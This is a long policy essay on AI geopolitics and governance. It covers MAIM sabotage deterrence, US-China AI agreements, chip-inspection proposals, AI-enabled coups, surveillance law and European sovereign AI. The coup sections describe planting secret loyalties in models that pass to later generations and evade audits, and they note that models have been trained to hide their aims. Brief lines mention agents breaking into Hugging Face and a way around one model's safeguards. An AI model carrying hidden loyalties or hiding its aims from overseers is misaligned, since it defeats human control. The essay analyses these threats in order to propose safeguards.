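Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one state a monopoly on superintelligence. Sabotage might therefore stop even a country that could otherwise win the race. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

An American superintelligence would endanger China if the Americans lost control of it, and may leave China at their mercy if they kept control. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's summary of the paper, concludes that a state that learns its rival is close to superintelligence has reason to stop it in either case. The state could begin by secretly sabotaging training runs and, if that failed, attack the data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the targets could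 include power supplies. If both countries expect such attacks, neither should try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

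They argue that sabotage would be quite easy at present. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most developers is poor, and a few suppliers make the essential chips and equipment.

The argument is a strong reason not to declare an American race for supremacy, because China would probably treat the declaration as a threat. But it does not show that private development is safer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier developers are planning for an intelligence recursion, and a company close to one would alarm the Chinese government too. A government could at least promise limits on behalf of the country and let foreign inspectors in.

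### Could a rival detect the project in time?

Frontier training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a large project is hard to hide. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips are training a new model, serving customers or running automated researchers. Two sites that use the same power could also produce models years apart in ability if one developer has better methods. A spy would need internal test results to judge progress.

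Barnett and Scher think MAIM is stable only if countries can closely monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. This conflicts with RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop such governments. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. A state that follows their advice accepts a greater risk that China will steal its models.

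They reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not show that MAIM would work. A government that cannot tell how far its rival has got may attack too early or too late. Their better answer is that countries could agree on inspections and ways to verify where chips are, and that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to.

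Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a country loses its project whether it halts the work or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that gradually increasing pressure would add to the country's losses and push it towards less dangerous methods, even if it did not stop.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursive AI self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. They also propose fully autonomous AI research as the "red line" that would justify sabotage. However, developers are automating their research step by step, so two governments could easily disagree about when one of them had crossed that line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague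 threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But progress inside a laboratory is much less obvious than a blackout.

The comparison with Iran also leaves out the greatest danger, which is nuclear retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them. MAIM gives good grounds for expecting sabotage, but much weaker grounds for expecting that sabotage would keep the peace.

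### The case that nobody should race

If recursive self-improvement could escape human control, the United States and China might both do better by slowing down. Barnett and Scher list seven things an American national project would have to get right, including staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping control of its AI and preventing an authoritarian takeover at home. If the project had a 90% chance of success at each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of achieving all seven. They expect a national project to be better than today's system at keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but more likely to lead to war.

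They want governments to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. A government could support building it without wanting to halt anything yet.

People inside the industry have also asked for a slower pace. AI company staff published an open letter in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

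Amodei's call is notable because he had earlier argued that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. But he runs a company near the front of the race, and a slower race might suit it. American competition law is a more practical obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products risk prosecution. The government would probably have to approve such an agreement, which would give it an important role without putting it in charge of development.

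Wang has become more worried too. In a 22 November essay, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

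On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Four days later, as Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, President Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged that AI stay under human control.

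The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

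The incident channel needs institutions that do not fully exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States has no such general requirement for AI developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover cases such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

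Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower limit that might not cover a single drone choosing its own target.

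VOA reports that neither government put the military understanding in a written statement after the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is broader than President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

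### An international agency

A real agreement to slow down AI development would need inspectors. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would agree on common safeguards, then check whether countries applied them, and eventually inspect data centres.

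Inspectors would keep a register of advanced chips, listed by identity number, and track them from the factory to the data centre. They could also send a calculation to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return the result in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was running, so companies could keep their secrets.

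Belfield would reward countries that accept inspection with access to advanced chips. That access will be worth less to China if it succeeds in making good chips of its own, and the United States kept chip controls out of its September proposal. Better training methods would also let a country do more with fewer hidden chips. Nuclear inspections have failed at times too, as when North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

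### The administration's reply

Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China lead. He said after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", although he also announced the joint guardrails. Bessent sees no conflict between competing with China and agreeing to the guardrails, because a rule on human involvement in military operations does not slow the development of new models.

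Bessent also argues that the best defence against Chinese models is "for our labs to continue at the frontier" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He blames Chinese models for any AI-based attack, which is wrong as a general claim. The attackers in the best-documented Chinese case used Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

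The warning about China taking the lead is more convincing, but how serious it is depends on how long a slowdown lasts and who joins it. If the United States stopped alone for a year, China would probably catch up. But American models still led the Artificial Analysis index in late September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training for weeks in August. If both countries slowed at the same rate and each could verify what the other was doing, the American lead would not shrink. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but thinks the two countries could cooperate more narrowly on the worst risks.

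In late November Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", an objection that has more to do with American investors than with China.

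## What state control would do to checks on power

A national AI project might keep the United States ahead of China, but it would also put the country's most capable AI under the control of the government, which could use it against Americans. Private development carries a similar danger, because a few unelected executives could gain much of the same power.

### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

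Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. AI that did their work could remove that need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines how this could happen once AI outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

A leader could openly demand AI that obeys him. For example, an army in a hurry might buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first if they conflict. Someone could also build in a secret loyalty, so that the AI appears to serve the army but works for another person. The head of an AI project could order his AI researchers to put this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. A few people could also keep the best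 models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack into the army's weapons.

The full scenario requires robots that can replace soldiers, which no army is known to have, and secret loyalties that survive the army's tests. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers the current methods basic and easy to discover. But a plotter would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

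A president could weaken checks on his power with much less advanced AI. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let them use these powers against chosen opponents. American law forbids a president from requesting a tax audit of a particular person, and it relies on tax officials to report such a request. If software chose and carried out the audits, there might be no official to report the request.

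### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these dangers against the benefits usually claimed for a merger: less racing, better security and a longer lead over China. It treats the longer lead as uncertain, because China might merge its own developers in response and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

The essay argues more confidently that a merger would concentrate power. No rival developer would remain with both the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than several competing companies could. Auditing would be less effective because the project's own AI might be the only one good enough to search for secret loyalties, and it might have one itself.

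Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and could bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government could drop these rules once they became inconvenient, whereas companies share their products because they would otherwise lose customers.

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from such an escape below 10%, but says that many people put it higher. Those people might reasonably prefer a single project, because each extra developer adds to the chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control.

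The authors also reject the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two developers could split the market and each make a profit. The authors think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

### The power of company heads

The head of a private developer could use the same methods as a president, and could more easily make AI models secretly loyal to him because his company trains them. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest risk here. An executive could demand access to a model without safeguards or monitoring, saying that it would make him more productive. As AI took over the research, fewer employees would be left to notice what he did with the model.

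Outsiders might not know how capable a company's best model is. As of April 2025, American developers did not have to disclose what their unreleased models could do. California has since started to require large developers to summarize some of the risks from models they use internally. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI, possibly a company, gradually becomes something like a world government.

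Company executives already make some decisions that people usually expect governments to make. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He feared the attack would escalate the war. He may have been right, but no voter, court or legislature took part in the decision.

| Check | On a government | On a company |
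|---|---|---|
| Removal of leaders | Elections and impeachment | Directors and shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes |
| Public records | Freedom-of-information laws, with exceptions for secrets | Reports to investors, mainly if the company is listed |
| Courts | The constitution and laws on official power | Contract, competition, consumer and criminal law |
| Staff | Can refuse unlawful orders and report abuses | Can resign and report crimes |
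| Rivals | Opposition parties and other levels of government | Other developers |

Some checks on companies are weak. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Journalists cannot use freedom-of-information laws to request a private developer's internal emails. The US Constitution mostly restricts governments, so a company would not normally violate a critic's right to free speech by cutting off his access to its model.

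A company has no police, prisons or power to tax, and its customers can leave. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that officials can seriously hurt even a leading developer. So for now, a government that abuses AI can do its citizens more harm than a company can. That could change if the government came to depend on one company's models to run its armed forces, because officials might then be afraid to enforce the law against the company.

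State ownership would in principle subject AI developers to elections and constitutional limits. A secret programme would weaken these checks, because voters cannot judge what they do not know about. A private company working under secret contracts might escape even more of these checks, since it could keep its own records private and the government could classify the rest.

### How the government buys data it would need a warrant to demand

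Imagine a teacher in Ohio lets a weather app use her location. The app's owner sells her phone's movements to a data broker, labeled with an advertising number instead of her name. A federal agency then buys the broker's records for the whole city. One phone spends every night at a certain house and every weekday at a school, and property records show who owns the house. The agency can now identify her and see that she also visited a clinic, a mosque and a protest.

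KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) reports that tools for this kind of tracking already exist. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. TechSpot notes that the ruling does not explicitly cover data that brokers sell. Agencies therefore treat buying this data as lawful, and no judge has to approve it. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys location data, although his predecessor had indicated in 2023 that it had stopped, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Tom Cotton defended the practice, while Senator Ron Wyden said it violates the Fourth Amendment's protection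 against unreasonable searches.

Analysts' time is a practical limit on this surveillance, and AI removes it. If an analyst needs half an hour to trace one phone, tracing 100,000 phones from a demonstration would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software could do it much faster. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could assemble "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" from such records.

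Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. A contract for "all lawful uses" would permit this unless it contained an exception. British law is stricter about bulk data. Intelligence agencies need a warrant approved by a minister and a judicial commissioner for large collections of data on people who are mostly of no interest to them, although Parliament loosened the rules in 2024 for data in which people expect little privacy.

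### Section 702 and the searches nobody counted

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides another way around warrants. It lets American agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Officials can then search the collected messages for an American's name. The FBI made 3.4 million such searches in 2021, according to *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026).

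A special court that meets in secret supervises the programme. In March 2026 it objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, but still approved another year of surveillance. The government had not published the ruling by October, despite its own deadline of 13 September, according to the WIRED report in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Patel has said that more than 99% of the FBI's searches follow the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that this figure leaves out searches that nobody logged, because auditors cannot check them.

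Section 702 expired in June, but existing court orders allow the agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a renewal with new reviews and criminal penalties, and that the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In November two leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, pushed for a renewal before the new Congress meets. Privacy groups want lawmakers to require warrants for searching Americans' messages and for buying information from data brokers.

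### Who can look inside a classified programme?

A court can usually review government surveillance only if somebody sues, and people under secret surveillance rarely know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The secret surveillance court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006, but an ordinary appeals court did not find it illegal until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Anthropic could sue much sooner because the Pentagon had announced that it was punishing the company.

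Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, have staff with security clearances and can examine secret programmes. But the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be notified. The president can also replace inspectors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Trump also fired all three Democrats on the board that reviews programmes like Section 702, and that the FBI closed the office that audited its own searches.

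The Pentagon has also removed basic information about who runs its AI office. After Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence", the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. By 24 November its redesigned website named only Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, fewer leaders than earlier versions had named. The Pentagon did not provide a current organisation chart. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel in charge of Maven had left that job and that several other senior posts were empty.

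Members of Congress who want to investigate a strike like the one at Minab need to know whom to question. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". A short list of names does not prove that anyone is misusing AI, and the Pentagon may simply be reorganising.

Congress is also considering stricter rules for the Pentagon's suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill that Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced by early October. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report thefts of weights within 72 hours of discovery,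 and dangerous flaws or behaviour within seven days of determining that they were serious. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

These reports could help the Pentagon identify who had a chance to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but they would do much less to show the public how the Pentagon uses the models. Gillibrand's broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026), would restrain the Pentagon more directly by banning most autonomous lethal weapons and requiring clear human responsibility.

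### Safeguards against a takeover

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Spreading one secret loyalty through the whole army | All the weapons makers rely on the same model |
| Shared control of training runs | Training a disloyal model in secret | The people who must approve a run work together, or someone hides it |
| Independent audits | Hiding a loyalty in a finished model | The auditors have weaker AI than the developer |
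| Divided command of weapons | A coup by one commander | A president replaces the officers who object |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Open misuse by a leader | Someone retrains the model or deceives it about the law |

The Pentagon signed AI agreements with eight companies in 2026, which gives it part of the first safeguard. Forethought warns that having several weapons makers would not help much if they all used the same AI to design weapons. Keeping several developers would also preserve some of the racing between them that a merger would end.

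Shared control could reduce that racing without a merger. Developers would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Contracts could also let either the government or the company veto especially dangerous projects. The vetoes would not help if a president and a company head both wanted such a project, so Forethought also wants legislators from all major parties to have access to information about the most capable models.

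Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* argues that nobody can trust companies or governments indefinitely, so developers should build respect for liberty into the models. The article compares this to encryption, which protects messages regardless of government policy. The comparison is weak because good encryption works even against the company that wrote the software, while anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. Training a model to refuse certain requests would therefore restrain ordinary users better than the people in charge of the model, unless retraining required several people's approval.

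Refusals also conflict with the military's need for weapons that reliably follow orders. Suppose officers give an AI system 10,000 orders, one of which is unlawful, and the system wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders to stop the one unlawful order. A mistaken refusal during a missile attack could get a ship's crew killed, and an enemy could learn to provoke refusals by making its soldiers look like civilians. The Pentagon already objects to limits that suppliers set, and one federal appeals court has accepted a model's trained refusals as grounds for designating its maker a supply-chain risk.

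A Forethought paper acknowledges that people may not trust military AI to decide which orders are lawful. Human soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but AI could help a leader invent a convincing legal excuse for a less obvious crime. The paper tentatively suggests a simpler rule: autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home. This would require less legal judgement, although a drone would still have to determine its location when an enemy jammed its navigation.

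Armed forces could also require several officers to approve an order to a large group of weapons, and give people an off switch that does not depend on the model. Getting these approvals takes time, which a ship's crew may not have when a missile is approaching. An order to use armed drones inside the United States would seldom be that urgent, so the Pentagon could accept the delay.

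## Can public investment keep democracies able to defend and govern themselves?

Elections, courts and Congress can restrain how an American president uses AI at home. They offer much less protection to a Portuguese or Canadian ministry that relies on an American model, which the supplier or the US government could withdraw. Several allied governments are therefore funding sovereign AI, which they could use without depending on foreign suppliers.

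The broadest aim of such spending is to preserve civilisational capacity, meaning a society's ability to defend and govern itself and to keep the knowledge and industry this requires. Nobody can measure anything so broad directly, but its parts are easier to examine:

| Part | What AI could add | What dependence or lost skills could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Faster analysis of intelligence, quicker repair of software flaws | A model the armed forces need in a crisis |
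| Working government | Quicker decisions on taxes, benefits and health care | Staff who can still do the work by hand |
| Industry and energy | Higher output, and customers for new power stations | Profits that go abroad, and electricity that other users need |
| Skilled people | Better tools, and a reason for engineers to stay | Training for junior staff, and researchers who emigrate |

An idle public data centre adds nothing to any of these, but a foreign model that shortens hospital waiting lists adds something for as long as the hospital can use it.

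### What happens when Washington withdraws a model

Anthropic received the US export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline at 5:21 p.m. (11:21 p.m. in Brussels) on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company also switched off Mythos 5 because the order covered both models and barred even its own foreign employees from using them. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards and said it had found only minor, known software flaws.

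This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access* reports that the controls covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals.

A European ministry that receives 5,000 appeals about benefits each day might use an American model to draft replies, with an official spending two minutes checking each one. The checking would take about 167 hours a day, or 24 officials working seven hours each. If the ministry lost access to the model and each reply took an official 12 minutes, it would need 143 officials. If it had already cut the team to 24, it could answer only 840 of the 5,000 appeals each day.

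Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few offices can have depended on it, although National Law Review warns that some software adopts a supplier's latest model automatically. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so a well-prepared ministry could have switched to one within hours and then checked that its drafts still stated the law correctly.

An order covering every American model would be much worse. The ministry would need a French or open model and servers to run it on, and public purchasing often takes months. Storing the ministry's data in Frankfurt would not help if an American company ran the data centre, because that company would still have to obey American export law.

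The US government has good reason to use this power rarely, since each use gives foreign customers a reason to leave American suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump had told officials to promote exports of American AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls the June order a reversal of that policy. In a smaller case in 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself, but the court reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

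### Losing the ability to do the work by hand

The ministry's remaining officials may also have forgotten how to write a reply. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* gives some evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. Before doctors at four Polish centres started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of patients. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a change in patients may explain part of the fall.

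Government work could suffer in a similar way. Junior officials learn the rules by handling simple cases, which are also the easiest to give to a model. If a tax office gave those cases to a model for ten years, it might have few people left who could spot a bad decision, let alone take over from the software.

A nationally owned model would cause the same loss of skill as a foreign one. A better remedy is regular practice without the model, like the manual flying that airline pilots do in simulators. This takes staff time, so a finance ministry looking for savings may be tempted to cut it.

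### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants to help companies build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the plan in February 2025. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. According to Agence Europe, the most powerful of Europe's existing "AI factories", the earlier public computing centres, has 25,000.

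Of the €30 billion announced for the plan, at least €20 billion is to come from private investors and up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The Czech newspaper e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that the public share was originally going to be €20 billion. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which national governments must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which those governments have not yet agreed on.

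Even the full €10 billion is small by American standards. SpaceX planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, some of it in rockets and satellites. At that rate, it would invest the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed in about five days, and the full €10 billion in about seven weeks.

The €30 billion may also be too little for what the Commission wants. It would pay for roughly 0.6 gigawatts across all seven sites at the price Nvidia's Jensen Huang has quoted, $50–60 billion per gigawatt. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that Portugal has promised its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, about a quarter of a gigawatt. Seven sites that size would need about 1.8 gigawatts, so either private investors will have to pay far more or the sites will be smaller. The Portuguese site would use about 2.3 terawatt-hours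 a year if it ran constantly at full power, more than 4% of the country's electricity.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and national governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is working, rather than pay for construction directly. The EU's purchases can reach 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and governments must at least match them. For a €5 billion site with €3 billion of computing equipment, public purchases would total about €1 billion, or 20% of the site's cost, if governments only matched the EU's maximum. This protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens, but companies have to raise all the money first and find other customers.

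Some bidders doubt that those customers exist. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which industry experts said very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules split each site's capacity equally between training models and using them, while the experts estimate demand at about 30% for training and 70% for use. These bidders would gain from better terms, but their complaint is consistent with Deutsche Telekom's public caution about the economics, described in TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

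The programme is also late. Officials originally hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but they did not invite bids until July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had bid. The deadline is now 30 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium sites.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called the delay "very regrettable", according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said national governments had asked for more time to arrange the money. Companies and governments had earlier proposed 77 projects, although she had expected only four or five, but these expressions of interest did not commit anyone to pay. If the winners sign contracts in mid-2027 and use the full 18 months allowed for construction,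 their sites will open around the end of 2028.

The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies without ending it. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Large American cloud companies may also rent capacity as "anchor customers", and Open Future notes that the services they run there need not meet all of a site's sovereignty conditions. Chips installed in Europe are still safer than a subscription to a model, because a new American order could stop future deliveries but would not normally switch off the chips already there.

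Existing public computers have produced some useful work. In 2025 the Latvian company Tilde used a European supercomputer in Finland to train an open model with 30 billion weights for European languages, several of which commercial developers serve poorly. The model was far behind the best models, but because it is open, a Latvian ministry can keep a copy. Europe may not need subsidies to build every new site. e15 reports that the Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and will open it even if its gigafactory bid fails.

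### Britain, France and Canada

Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in small companies rather than giant data centres. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises a £500 million fund, investments of £1 million to £10 million, fast visas for foreign staff, and up to one million hours of chip time for each start-up on Britain's largest AI supercomputers.

A million chip-hours would run only about 417 chips for 100 days. A start-up could use that time to perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations on chips like those in Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol. That is 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, a model from 2023, but enough to train a specialised model or adapt an existing one. Potential Sciences, which received both money and computing time in November, is building a model that calculates how chemicals behave from the laws of physics.

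The fund also backs hardware and defence companies. It invested in the chip designer Fractile in the same round as CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. Fractile is worth more than £5 billion according to Cabinet Office figures, so an investment of £10 million would buy about 0.2% of it. A stake that small would not let Britain prevent a sale, though the government has separate legal powers to block takeovers that threaten national security. Ministers present another investment, in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI, as a way to depend less on foreign infrastructure (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026).

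A £100 million purchasing scheme is the part of the British programme most likely to improve everyday government. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes contracts for start-ups that work on problems such as hospital productivity and cyber security. The companies can receive some money in advance and keep their inventions. The first competitions opened on 31 August, so it is too early to judge the results.

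France relies heavily on Mistral, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns a small share, but private investors have paid for most of the company's growth. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines. Mistral also announced a data centre near Paris that year, with 18,000 Nvidia processors. France has a developer whose models its armed forces can run on French computers, but the country depends on one company that could fall behind or run short of money. The government cannot stop Mistral's researchers from taking jobs in California, although it can block a foreign takeover.

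Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for AI computing in 2024. It set aside up to C$1 billion for public computers, C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and C$300 million to help researchers and smaller firms pay for computing. An early award of up to C$240 million helped the Toronto developer Cohere buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by an American company, CoreWeave. The data stay in Canada, but the US government could still put pressure on CoreWeave.

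| Programme | Public money | Computing power | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €1 billion of EU money firmly committed, up to €10 billion planned with national budgets | None yet | Bidding still open |
| Britain's Sovereign AI | £500 million fund and £100 million purchasing scheme | Time on existing supercomputers | Stakes in start-ups, no public evidence yet of better services |
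| France and Mistral | A small state stake and government contracts | Mistral's own data centre and rented capacity | Commercial and open models, and an agreement with the armed forces |
| Canada and Cohere | C$2 billion plan, and up to $1.6 billion agreed for Cohere in 2026 | Rented capacity in Canada, with public machines planned | Commercial models, early trials in government |

### Four ways to depend less on American developers

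A country could try to build frontier models itself. It would then have a model that no foreign government could withdraw in a crisis, and it could bargain with foreign suppliers as an equal. Having a frontier model matters most in cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. The main objection is cost. Even Britain would struggle to pay for a one-gigawatt site and replace its chips every few years to keep up. American companies could also hire away its best researchers.

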